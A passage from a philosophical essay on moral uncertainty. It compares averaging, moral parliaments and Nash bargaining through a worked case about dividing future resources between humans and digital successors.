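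Timid theories usually put an upper limit on value. On such a theory, 10¹⁵ happy successors might already be almost as good as any larger number. Beckstead and Thomas object that what people should do would then depend on events they cannot affect. If distant galaxies already contained enough happy beings, value would be close to its limit, and creating more on Earth would hardly matter. Bradley Monton objects, and Baker agrees, that the welfare of one more orphan matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted.

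Philosophers disagree about which drawback to accept. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues for accepting fanatical verdicts. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* contends that rejecting them in full generality conflicts with three very plausible principles: a minimal dominance principle, that the "better than" relation never runs in a circle, and that any outcome could be made better or worse. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends the commonsense view that a tiny chance of a vast gain is not always worth more than a sure good.

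Moral uncertainty makes moderation even harder. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's main reply to the fanaticism objection is that the same problem arises when people are uncertain about the facts, so whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts this. A person may be able to avoid fanaticism in her own affairs by having preferences with an upper limit, but she can't limit how much value is possible according to the moral theories she finds credible. Total utilitarianism, for example, sets no upper limit on value, whatever her own preferences.

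Beckstead and Thomas prove a similar result. They assume that a person and every theory she finds credible rank risky options by expected utility, and that she never goes against a ranking on which all those theories agree. Her utilities must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with a positive weight on each. If even one theory has no upper limit on utility, the sum normally has none either, so her preferences are reckless. The proof does not require any particular rate of exchange between the theories, so the result holds even if she doubts how to compare them.

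She could instead ignore any theory below some minimum credence. But the result would then depend on how she divides views into theories, as it does under My Favorite Theory. With a minimum of 0.1%, she would ignore the impartial view entirely, despite having 50% credence in it, if she divided it into a thousand variants of 0.05% each.

No remedy aimed at tiny probabilities would help someone with 5% credence in the impartial view. Having very low credence in the "hysterical" version of that view wouldn't help her either, because the large numbers in the illustration come from how many successors there could be, and so arise even on the ordinary version. To reject B at that credence, she needs a reason to doubt the million-to-one comparison, or to doubt that she should average over moral views at all.

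### Whether enormous stakes create a duty

Greaves and Ord's results concern which outcomes are better, not whether people must bring about the best one. Many moral views include personal *prerogatives*, which allow people to care about their own lives and projects more than an impartial observer would. Even if B were better in expectation, humanity might have a prerogative not to choose it.

In their *stakes-sensitivity argument*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that when a great deal of good is at stake, such prerogatives and even prohibitions tend to be insignificant by comparison, so people ought to do whatever is best. They use this to argue for a duty to improve the long-term future.

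Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that the principle is false. In a well-known example from T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for everyone watching. Many people think we should rescue Jones however many viewers there are. Yet with enough viewers, their combined enjoyment may well make leaving him there the better outcome. If so, people may sometimes reject the better outcome no matter how much better it is.

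Mogensen admits that this example does not settle questions about the future, because it weighs a serious harm to one person against trivial benefits to many, and good lives for successors are not trivial. His main argument concerns the ethics of creating people. In his example, Hiroko can conceive a child now who will be born blind, or wait a year and have a different child who will be sighted. Mogensen assumes that blindness would make the first child's life go less well. He says it would be better for Hiroko to wait, but that she plausibly has no obligation to.

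Mogensen supports this with two other choices. Hiroko would be permitted to have the blind child rather than no child, and to have no child rather than a sighted one. Anyone who says she must have the sighted child rather than the blind one needs to explain why, and he finds no good explanation. If she somehow faced the choice repeatedly, she would presumably be permitted to choose the same way each time. The total loss of value could then grow without limit and still not create a duty.

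To explain how so much value could fail to create a duty, Mogensen uses the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that *justify* an action and reasons that *require* it. You may break a lunch date to save a stranger's life at great risk to yourself. You may also stay at home playing video games rather than take that risk. But you may not break the lunch date to play video games. Saving the stranger is a strong enough reason to justify breaking the promise, but it doesn't require you to give up even a trivial pleasure. Mogensen suggests that the value of creating a happy life might work the same way and never require anyone to create one.

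On this suggestion, humanity could be justified in giving up its wealth, perhaps even its future, for 8 × 10¹⁵ happy successors, but it would not be obliged to. Someone could agree that B is by far the best outcome and still think it permissible to choose A or C.

Letting the view with more at stake decide protects humanity less once successors exist, because the question is then how to share resources with beings who need them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ethical views on which only existing people matter no longer favor humans at that point. Under simple utilitarianism, people should transfer everything to the successors and let humanity perish if humanity were no longer useful. On many other views, giving away your own possessions is more than duty requires, and taking other people's possessions to give away is wrong.

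A person who is unsure whether Mogensen is right faces the problem of averaging again. Because a permission adds no weight to an average, a small credence that there *is* a duty to create the best future could still determine what they should do. His argument therefore protects humanity's prerogative only for someone who is almost certain of it or who does not average over moral views.

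## The moral parliament

Averaging over moral views gives a view more influence the more it has at stake. A *moral parliament* ties influence to credence instead. Someone using this method imagines an assembly where each moral theory she takes seriously has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. She then does what the assembly decides.

Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006, developed it with Toby Ord and sketched it in a 2009 blog post. His example was someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would let her live mostly selfishly, but she might give some of her income to existential risk research. Bostrom admitted that the model was "imprecise and under-determined". In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* (2014), users of the forum LessWrong tried to make it precise through small contributions in the comments.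 *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gave the first full academic statement. People can now try the idea with Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, in which imaginary delegates divide money among charitable projects.

### How the parliament decides

The version that Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer has four steps:

1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence, for example one for each percentage point.
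2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree to support a compromise.
3. Each delegate votes for one option. The delegates believe that a lottery will pick the winner, and that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.
4. In fact there is no lottery, and the option with the most votes wins.

The pretended lottery is meant to protect minorities. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, a bloc of 51 could ignore the other 49. Because they believe in the lottery, the 51 expect a 49% chance of losing, so they have a reason to offer concessions. Delegates even have a reason to win over a lone colleague who plans to vote for something they find appalling, because they believe her vote gives that option a 1% chance.

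A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost nobody supported. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice that no lottery took place, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they never find out.

Voting theory offers some independent support for using chance in this way. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, consider three factions, each with a favorite option that the others dislike, and a compromise that everyone likes almost as much as their favorite. If one faction has a majority and people vote strategically, the usual methods elect that faction's favorite. Drawing a ballot at random does not produce the compromise either, because each voter still does best by naming her favorite.

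One method they propose adds conditional promises. A voter who rates an option at 13 out of 100 promises to approve it if fewer than 13% of voters do not approve it. The method then draws a ballot at random and, from the options approved on that ballot, elects the one approved by the most voters overall. A compromise that everyone rates above zero is certain to win.

Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions, scoring each voter's satisfaction from 0% for her least preferred option to 100% for her favorite. Average satisfaction was about 67% with most of the majority-based methods and 57% with a plain random ballot. It was 61% when voters could combine chance with promises that depended on what others did. So using chance to protect minorities lowered average satisfaction modestly.

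### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views, one of which is a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare.

| View | Delegates | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | Pork pie |
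| Pigs' welfare counts too, but clams' is negligible | 30 | Linguine with clams |
| All animals' welfare counts | 10 | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

My Favorite Theory recommends the pie, and My Favorite Option recommends the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, and averaging would probably give the same result. Sixty delegates strongly oppose pork and ten strongly oppose clams, but nobody strongly opposes curry. Newberry and Ord add that the example has too little detail for a formal verdict.

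The curry could still lose. It is the worst dinner on the humans-only view, so those 40 delegates won't give up a 40% chance of pie unless they get something in return, such as votes on another motion. The other 60 could outvote them, but they have little reason to unite because they believe a lottery will decide the dinner. Suppose the 20 no-pork delegates, who don't mind which of the other dishes wins, vote for curry. The pie then has 40 votes, and the linguine and the curry have 30 each. The linguine voters see nothing to gain by switching to curry, because they think the pie would still have a 40% chance. The pie wins, even though 60 delegates find it seriously wrong.

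Newberry and Ord say that the parliament, unlike My Favorite Theory, does not depend on how people divide views into theories, because delegates vote as individuals. That is true when the variants of a view all favor the same option. But suppose 51 impartial delegates split their votes among ten designs for successors, while 49 linear human-centered delegates vote for option A. Option A wins, though a majority would have preferred any of the ten designs to it.

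### A parliament on humanity's future

In the worked case, A gives all resources to humans, B gives all to digital minds, and C gives humans 0.01%. Suppose 60 delegates represent the satiable human-centered view and 40 represent the impartial view. The table shows what each group expects from the assumed lottery, on that group's own scale from 0 to 1.

| Human-centered delegates vote for | Impartial delegates vote for | Human-centered group expects | Impartial group expects |
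|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | C | 0.9 | 0.9999 |
| A | C | 0.96 | 0.39996 |
| C | B | 0.54 | 0.99994 |

Both groups do much better if everyone votes for C than if they all vote for their favorites, so they have good reason to make a deal, and C wins with 100 votes. Shulman and Bostrom recommend much the same exchange, in which both sides accept a lower chance of A and of B in return for a higher chance of C. They think it makes sense both as a hedge against moral error and as political realism.

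The deal has to be binding, because each group does better by voting for its own favorite whatever the other group does. Once the impartial delegates have committed to C, the human-centered delegates could raise their expected score from 0.9 to 0.96 by voting for A. If both groups vote for their favorites, their expected scores are 0.6 and 0.4. How delegates should handle such prisoners' dilemmas was already a question in the 2014 discussion, and conditional promises like those in Heitzig and Simmons's method are one answer.

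The human-centered majority also concedes only because it is mistaken about the rules. A would win outright with 60 votes, so a majority that knew the real rules would have no reason to give up anything.

Unlike averaging, the parliament gives the same answer whatever the stakes ratio. Each group compares the options only on its own scale, so the deal on C is equally attractive whether k is 1 or a million.

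The outcome depends on how hard the delegates bargain. They could agree on 55 votes for A and 45 for C, which would give the human-centered group an expected 0.955 and the impartial group about 0.45. Both figures are higher than without a deal, but A would then win outright and successors would get nothing. The delegates could also propose new divisions of the resources, and the impartial group would accept any that left successors more than 40%, since it expects only 0.4 without a deal. The voting rule does not determine which of these deals they should reach, so the model also needs a theory of bargaining.

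If the 60 delegates represent the linear human-centered view instead, no deal helps both sides. C is worth only 0.0001 to them, compared with the 0.6 they expect from the lottery. Dividing the resources 60 to 40 would give both groups what they already expect. So the 60 delegates vote for A, which wins, and the person's 40% credence in the impartial view has no effect.

Now suppose 30 delegates represent the satiable view, 30 the linear view and 40 the impartial view. The satiable and impartial delegates can agree on C, which wins by 70 votes to 30. The satiable group's expected score rises from 0.6 to 0.93 and the impartial group's from 0.4 to 0.7. The linear group's falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and its delegates can't offer either of the other groups a better deal.

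### Compromises that averaging misses

Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament fits people's intuitions about compromise better than averaging does. They imagine a graph that plots how choiceworthy each option is on two theories. Two extreme options sit at opposite ends, each excellent on one theory and barely conscionable on the other. Averaging never picks a compromise below the straight line between them, and it picks one just above the line only for a narrow range of credences and exchange rates. Yet many people would choose such a compromise over either extreme.

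The case for Option C doesn't depend on this argument, because its scores of 0.9 and 0.9999 put it far above the line. The argument matters more for a compromise that scores, say, 0.55 on both views. At equal credences, averaging favors this compromise only if k is between about 0.82 and 1.22. In an evenly divided parliament, each side expects only 0.5 without a deal, so delegates on both sides can agree to vote for the compromise whatever k is.

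The compromise can win even in a 60 to 40 parliament. If 80 delegates vote for it and 20 vote for A, the human-centered delegates expect 0.64 and the species-neutral delegates expect 0.44, which is more than either group expects without a deal. But the lottery they bargained over never takes place, so the compromise wins outright and the human-centered delegates get only 0.55, less than the 0.6 they expected from refusing.

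The argument fails for options below the line, at least in the version of the parliament that Newberry and Ord prefer. Suppose a compromise scores 0.45 on both views. Each half of an evenly divided parliament would prefer its supposed 50% chance of getting its favorite option. One participant in the 2014 discussion gave a more extreme example, in which the compromise is only 1% better than the worst option for each side and the delegates prefer a coin toss. Whenever an option's two scores add up to less than 1, at least one side prefers the lottery, whatever the credences. The parliament could reach such compromises only if its delegates disliked risk or its rules excluded extreme options. Newberry and Ord claim only that some versions of the parliament would choose such compromises.

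### Cycles, separate sittings and the missing constitution

A parliament's choices can also be cyclical. Newberry and Ord show this with three theories that each have a third of the delegates. In the worked case, the theories might be the satiable human-centered view, one that gives most weight to avoiding extreme inequality between kinds of beings, and one that values having many kinds of beings.

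| View | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable human-centered | A | C | B |
| Against extreme inequality | B | A | C |
| For many kinds of beings | C | B | A |

If only two of the options are available, there is no third option to compromise on, so the majority wins. Two thirds of the delegates prefer B to A, two thirds prefer C to B, and two thirds prefer A to C. Someone who started with A and followed these majorities would pay a small fee to swap it for B, then for C, then for A again, and would end up with the same option and less money.

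Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. They also regard it as almost necessary for avoiding fanaticism, since by Beckstead's result the only alternative is timidity.

Another problem with deciding each question separately is that delegates cannot concede a choice that matters little to them in exchange for one that matters more. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd proposes giving each theory a share of the person's resources and letting the theories' representatives trade, and he uses an example to show what is lost without trade. A person with equal credence in two theories has 100 units of a resource to spend on project 1 or project 2, and later another 100 to spend on project 2 or project 3. On the first theory, a unit spent on projects 1, 2 and 3 is worth 10, 2 and 1. On the second, the values are 1, 2 and 10. If each representative spends half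 the resources on each occasion, the result is worth 750 on both theories. If the first theory's representative controls all the spending on the first occasion and the second theory's representative controls it all on the second, the result is worth 1,100 on both.

When a moral parliament has only one decision to make, its delegates have nothing to trade. The 2014 discussion includes a case with two options, where a slightly more credible theory favors the first by a tiny margin and its rival favors the second by a vast one. The parliament still chooses the first. Participants suggested giving the minority something to trade by letting delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, or by adding dummy bills that nobody will carry out.

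These problems would disappear if the parliament met once and settled every choice in the person's life, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Newberry and Ord recommend convening it when a decision has serious moral stakes and fairly clear options. They leave the exact boundaries to common sense.

They also admit that there is no agreed constitution to copy, since real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and that designing the ideal moral parliament may be about as hard as designing an ideal government. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a survey accompanying its tool, adds that no voting method meets every reasonable requirement. The survey also distinguishes voting, in which one body decides for everyone, from bargaining, in which each worldview controls part of a budget and can spend it independently. Rethink Priorities considers bargaining a more literal model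 of a charity or a movement than of an individual, who can hardly let a view she thinks is probably false guide part of her conduct.

The parliament's constitution largely determines the result. Newberry and Ord point out that if the largest party has absolute power, the parliament is equivalent to My Favorite Theory. If delegates score every option honestly and the highest total wins, it is equivalent to averaging. The moral parliament is therefore better seen as a framework for comparing methods than as a single method.

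Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates but had no full definition of it. The worked case shows why a ban matters. Suppose someone again proposes option D, a universe of miserable digital minds and no humans. On the impartial view, D is nineteen times as far below A as B is above A. For linear human-centered delegates, D is no worse than B, so ten of them could threaten to vote for D instead of A unless the impartial group gave way. Carrying out the threat would lower the linear group's expected score by 0.1 and the impartial group's by 1.9, so the impartial delegates would have strong reason to give in. The ban would have to rule out such threats but still allow ordinary hard bargaining.

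### Trading influence between possible universes

Letting delegates trade over everything also leads to a puzzle raised by Wei Dai, a contributor to the same forum. In it, Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present, while Eve is an egoist who cares much more about the near future.

Tom and Eve think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support only about 10¹²⁰ computations. Otherwise, they think it can support a far larger number, written as a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. They agree that if the universe is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, which is $1 million. If it is huge, Eve will give Tom $100,000.

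Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom loses the same amount on average, but he cares about what his money can achieve, and in the huge universe it could help secure vastly more happy lives. The deal is good for him if a dollar there is worth more than ten times as much as a dollar in the small universe. So by their own judgment when they make it, the deal is a *Pareto improvement*, meaning that it benefits at least one of them and harms neither. Later they learn that the universe is probably the small one, and Tom owes Eve everything.

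Wei Dai argues that the delegates in one person's parliament would make the same kind of deal. Those who care about vast futures would have given up their votes in a small universe for more votes in a huge one. Our best guess is that the universe can support only a finite amount of computation, so if the person should act as though the deal had been made, delegates who care little about vast futures now control her parliament.

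Option C would not prevent this. Suppose the two universes are equally likely, humanity's survival matters equally in both, and all 100 delegates have agreed to vote for C in either one. The impartial delegates offer to let A win if the universe is small. In return, ten delegates will vote for B instead of C if it is huge. The human-centered group gains 0.1 in the small universe and loses 0.09 in the huge one, so it accepts. The impartial group loses nearly everything in the small universe and gains only a hundred-thousandth of what is at stake in the huge one. That is still a good trade on the impartial view if the huge universe has more than about 100,000 times as much at stake. If the universe turns out to be small, humans get everything. The size of the possible future, which gave the impartial view too much influence under averaging, can therefore leave that view with no influence in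 this parliament.

The same reasoning can also favor the impartial view. Before the person knew how powerful she would be, impartial delegates would have traded influence over her choices as an ordinary citizen for more influence if she ever helped divide the resources of the future, as she does in the worked case. So the result depends on which of her past uncertainties we assume the delegates bargained over, and the model has no rule for choosing.

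Replying to richard_ngo's *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* (2019), Wei Dai called the puzzle a central open problem for the model and was surprised that philosophers had written so little about it. He added that a version of it also affects averaging. Another participant suggested giving every delegate the same attitude to the distant future, or separating that question from the one about egoism, but suspected that the problem would return in another form. It probably would, because human-centered and impartial delegates could care equally about every century and still disagree about how much more a huge universe matters than a small one.

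Requiring delegates to make only conditional deals, whose terms depend on what the person later learns, would not help, because Tom and Eve's deal is already conditional, and both are happy for Tom to lose everything if the universe is small. Banning such deals would leave the person with plans that are worse than others on every theory she takes seriously.

Newberry and Ord's parliament avoids the puzzle by meeting only when a decision comes up. By then, the person already believes that the universe is small, so the impartial delegates have no reason to accept votes in a huge universe in exchange for their own. But this also prevents useful trades across time. A parliament that decided everything at once would allow those trades, but it would have to plan for every way her evidence and moral credences might change.

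Lloyd proposes that a person should act on the contracts that the theories' representatives *would* have made if they had known then what she knows now. Tom would never have promised Eve his money if he had known that the universe was small, so in the parallel case the impartial delegates keep their votes. Lloyd treats changes in moral credence the same way, since he thinks neither old evidence nor old moral beliefs should govern what she does today.

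In Lloyd's main example, a person with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now and a 20% chance of another 100 later. Some of the later money could go to a project that is disastrous according to one of the theories. That theory's representative gives up control of all the present money in exchange for having about 75 of the later units, instead of 50, go to a project she approves of. If the later money does arrive, Lloyd concludes that only about 55 units should go to the approved project, because the other representative would have demanded better terms if he had known the money was coming.

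This solution weakens the insurance that made the contract worth having. If the first representative had known she would get only 55 units, she would have refused the contract, because her expected score would have been about −33 with it and 0 without it. Lloyd stipulates that the representatives believe their contracts will be strictly enforced. His method, like the pretended lottery, therefore requires negotiators to be mistaken about the rules.

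That seems a smaller drawback than letting an outdated guess about cosmology determine whether successors get anything. Someone who accepts Lloyd's solution can ignore the imagined deals about the size of the universe and her own power, because she now has good evidence about both. In the worked case, the impartial group keeps its 40 votes, and both groups again have good reason to agree on C.

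## Bargaining between the two views

The moral parliament's voting rule does not determine which deal the delegates would reach when several deals, including one on option C, would benefit both sides. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt address this with bargaining theory, which economists use to predict how people will divide the benefits of cooperating. Their model replaces the vote with bargaining between moral theories, and a person's credence in each theory is its bargaining weight.

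### The Nash solution

The model needs a *disagreement point*, the outcome assumed if the theories fail to reach a bargain. In 1950 John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains over that point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use an asymmetric version, which raises each gain to the power of the person's credence. For someone with credence p in a human-centered view and q in the impartial view, the solution is the option X that maximizes

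N(X) = (H(X) − H(d))^p × (I(X) − I(d))^q

H(X) and I(X) are option X's scores on the human-centered and impartial views, and d is the disagreement point. An option is eligible only if it scores at least as high as d on both views. Lotteries between options are eligible too, and a lottery's score on each view is the average score of its possible results.

Multiplying the two views' gains favors options that split the gains more evenly. With equal credences, gains of 5 and 5 beat gains of 2 and 8, because 25 is more than 16. An option that gives one view no gain has a product of zero.

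Nash derived his original rule from four conditions. Rescaling one party's scores should not change the outcome. No alternative to the chosen option should be better for one party and at least as good for the others. Parties in identical positions should do equally well. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen should not change the outcome. Only the product rule meets all four conditions. The asymmetric version drops the equal treatment condition, because a person's credences in the two views are seldom equal.

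The method needs no common unit because of the first condition. Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, and someone multiplies every impartial score by a million. Every option's product rises by the same factor, a million to the power of 0.4, or about 251, so the ranking stays the same. The stakes ratio k, which averaging needs, therefore has no effect.

This is an advantage only if the two views have no common unit. Lloyd, whose property rights approach has the same feature, considers someone who moves her credence from one theory to a version on which everything matters a hundred times more. Averaging could then give a very different answer, while his approach gives the same answer as before. He defends this by denying that theories can be compared at all, even when they look as similar as utilitarianism for all animals and utilitarianism for humans only. He argues that human welfare may matter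 more on the humans-only theory, where it is the only thing that matters, so he rejects the natural assumption that saving a human life is worth the same on both. His argument faces the same objection as equalizing the theories' ranges, which is that someone can come to care about successors without caring less about people.

### The solution in the worked case

Suppose that failing to agree gives each view its worst available score, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the "anti-utopia" point. It need not be an achievable outcome.

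Options A and B each give one view no gain, so their products are zero. At credences of 0.6 and 0.4, option C's product is about 0.94, compared with 0.51 for a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B.

If lotteries were not allowed, C would win whenever both views had credence above zero. With lotteries, it wins when credence in the human-centered view is between about 0.0001 and 0.9. In general, when lotteries are allowed, a compromise that scores h on the human-centered view and i on the impartial view wins when credence in the human-centered view is between 1 − i and h. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, a compromise worth 0.7 on both of two theories wins for credences from 0.3 to 0.7.

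When the person's credence in the human-centered view is above 0.9, the solution is a lottery between A and C. At a credence of 0.95, the two options are equally likely, and the human-centered view's expected score is 0.95. With this disagreement point, each view's expected score is always at least its best score multiplied by the person's credence in it.

On the linear human-centered view, C has no special advantage, and if the resources can be divided in any proportion, humans get a share equal to the person's credence in that view. Someone who is 60% confident in it should give humans 60% of the resources.

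The satiable view would also do better than C if other divisions were possible. Suppose again that every tenfold increase in human wealth adds the same amount of value. Since C scores 0.9, each tenfold increase is then worth 0.025. The table shows the human share under the Nash solution, still with the worst-case disagreement point.

| Credence in the human-centered view | Human share if the view is satiable | Human share if it is linear |
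|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 90% |

A little credence in the linear view changes this a lot. For the person with credence 0.3 in the satiable view, 0.2 in the linear view and 0.5 in the impartial view, C was the best option under averaging over a wide range of stakes. The Nash solution instead gives humans about 29%, because C leaves the linear view with only a ten-thousandth of what it could have, and a factor that close to zero makes the whole product much smaller.

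Factual doubt also has surprisingly little effect on the bargain. Suppose successors get 120 times as much life from the same resources but have only a 10% chance of being conscious. On the impartial view, B is still worth twelve times as much as A in expectation, and C still lies 99.99% of the way from A to B, so the bargain is the same as if successors were certainly conscious. It changes only if the chance falls below 1 in 120, because A is then better on the impartial view. Under averaging, the same 10% chance would cut the stakes ratio to about a tenth of its former value. Someone who thinks successors are probably unfeeling machines has good reason to object to a method that gives them as much as it would if she were sure they were conscious.

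### What happens if there is no deal

All these results depend on the disagreement point. The table shows how changing that point affects the worked case when the available options are A, B, C and lotteries between them.

| If the views fail to agree | Disagreement point (human-centered, impartial) | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Each view gets its worst score | (0, 0) | C for credences in the satiable view from 0.01% to 90% |
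| A lottery picks A or B, with chances equal to the credences | (p, q) | C from about 1% to 72% |
| Humanity continues at today's wealth, without successors | (0.775, 0) | C from about 0.001% to 55% |
| Humans keep everything | (1, 0) | A |
| Successors take everything | (0, 1) | B |

No bargain is possible in the last two rows, because the default is already the best option on one of the two views. That is the human-centered view if humans keep everything by default, and the impartial view if successors take everything.

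The third row assumes the billionfold growth in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration. Today's wealth is then nine tenfold steps below A, which gives it a score of 0.775. People would still be far richer under C than they are now, so both sides gain from C. But the human-centered side has less to lose if talks fail, so it can hold out for more. At 80% credence in the satiable view, the bargaining solution is a 55% chance of A and a 45% chance of C.

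In a real negotiation, the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree, depends largely on what each side can do without the other's consent. This would probably be true of negotiations between humans and their successors, where whoever controlled the power stations and the weapons would have the better fallback. But the bargaining here takes place within one person's deliberation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that it is only a metaphor, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if two moral theories failed to agree. They suggest choosing whichever disagreement point gives satisfactory verdicts.

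One of their candidates is the result of doing nothing. While humans are in charge, that probably means humans keep what they have. After successors have taken control, it could mean humans get nothing. A person whose moral credences hadn't changed might then have to choose A this year and B in thirty years. Her answer would have changed because control had shifted, even though the shift gave her no reason to think either view was more likely to be true. Another candidate is whatever would be best apart from morality, which for a human decision-maker would presumably be A.

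A default that lets humans keep what they already have because they are entitled to it would favor the human-centered view before the bargaining began. The two views disagree partly about whether existing owners may exclude beings who could use the resources far better. Appealing to the entitlement therefore doesn't show that the default is a fair starting point and not merely a fact about power.

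The worst-case point and the lottery between A and B are more neutral, because they depend only on the options and the person's credences. But the worst-case point can change when someone mentions a terrible option. If option D, the universe of miserable digital minds, sets the impartial view's worst score, A counts as a gain of 19 on that view and B as a gain of 20. Moving from A to C then raises the impartial gain by only about 5% and cuts the human-centered gain by 10%, so at equal credences the bargain selects A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt again propose considering only the Pareto frontier, which excludes D.

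A view with very low credence can also win if the disagreement point is bad enough for the other view. Suppose someone is 99% confident in the human-centered view and only A and B are available. Bargaining still selects B if failing to agree would be no worse than A on the impartial view and, on the human-centered view, would be more than 99 times as far below B as B is below A. A failure that left people in lasting misery might be that bad, and the human-centered side would then accept almost any agreement to avoid it. If C were also available, bargaining would select it instead, so a 1% credence in the impartial view would still give successors 99.99% of the resources. Bargaining does resist fanaticism better than averaging, because making the future larger doesn't strengthen the impartial side.

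### Splitting the future or tossing a coin for it

Many people who are unsure which of two causes matters more want to divide their money between them. Averaging rarely supports this if each additional dollar does as much good as the last. The Nash solution divides the money in proportion to credence, which seems to be a point in its favor.

However, Nash bargaining ranks some lotteries just as highly as a split. Someone with 60% credence in the linear human-centered view and 40% in the impartial view could give humans 60% of the resources, or hold a lottery in which humans have a 60% chance of getting everything and a 40% chance of getting nothing. Both choices score 0.6 on the linear view and 0.4 on the impartial view, and the Nash product depends only on these expected scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss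 a weighted coin for the whole sum.

One defense of randomizing is that if many people each toss a coin, their combined donations will be close to a proportional split. An objection is that this uses a rule for moral uncertainty to solve a separate problem of coordination. The defense is even weaker in the worked case, because humanity has only one future, so no other tosses could balance a loss.

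When there are only two options and no way to divide anything, a lottery may be all the method can offer. Greaves's *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* uses the credence-weighted lottery as the disagreement point and applies the method to someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, but thinks it might be seriously wrong. The solution is for that person to eat meat with a probability of 90%. Without C, someone with 60% credence in the human-centered view would likewise have to give A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance, and her strong intuition that neither side should lose everything would have no effect.

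Greaves also notes that people want to split their donations just as much when their uncertainty is factual, such as not knowing which of two charities is more effective. The Nash solution gives them no reason to split in that case, because each theory's score already averages over factual uncertainty. This suggests that the urge to split comes from something other than respect for rival moral theories. It might come from believing that the first dollars do more good than later ones, which averaging can take into account.

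The method also can't distinguish between options if a person has any credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. Nothing is a gain on such a theory, so every option's product is zero. Averaging doesn't have this problem. We could leave the theory out of the bargaining, but a theory on which the options differ only very slightly would still have the full influence its credence allowed, because the method ignores the size of each theory's unit.

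### Small and grand decisions

The result can also depend on how many choices the person considers together. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She also has $1 million to give either to homeless people nearby or to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell in the table gives the utilitarian score and then the common-sense score.

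| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate decisions, she should toss a coin for each, which gives an expected score of 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one decision with four options, she should let the two die and fund work on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both. This option follows each theory on the question that matters more under that theory.

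C is a compromise of this kind. Suppose the 0.01% that C reserves for humans is the solar system, and the human-centered view assigns a value of 0.9 to humanity keeping the solar system and 0.1 to humanity keeping the rest of the universe. A person with equal credence in the two views should choose C if she decides about both together. If she decides about each separately, she should toss a coin for each, which leaves a one-in-four chance that humans lose both.

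Planning a whole life at once would avoid such results, but it is as impractical here as it was for the parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that choosing any smaller set of decisions to include seems arbitrary. Averaging usually gives the same answer whether decisions are made separately or together, as long as all the theories treat the moral issues as separate.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) answers that a person's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. No one can settle every contingency in advance, but almost anyone can choose among Jenny's four combinations. This seems right for Jenny, but it is less satisfactory when different bodies control different parts of the future, since perhaps none of them can decide on C. The answer also means that two people with the same moral credences could have to act differently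 because one can plan further ahead.

In the 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, mainly because of the coin toss and the problem of small decisions. They thought the best reason to disagree was bargaining's resistance to fanaticism. The 2024 journal version, as quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, concludes that bargaining is neither obviously superior to averaging nor clearly inferior. Kaczmarek and colleagues also cite unpublished work by Lloyd arguing that equalizing the theories' spread before averaging creates a problem of small decisions too. If Lloyd is right, that problem is not a reason to prefer the version of averaging that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mainly compare with bargaining.

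### Giving each view its own resources

Other philosophers start by dividing the person's resources among the theories. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines a person as a group of sub-agents, each certain of one moral theory. Each sub-agent controls a share of the person's money and time equal to her credence in its theory, and they trade whenever both sides gain. Lloyd takes a similar approach, and he, Plant and Kaczmarek call the idea *Moral Marketplace Theory* in their joint article. Its disagreement point is the outcome in which each sub-agent spends its share as it likes.

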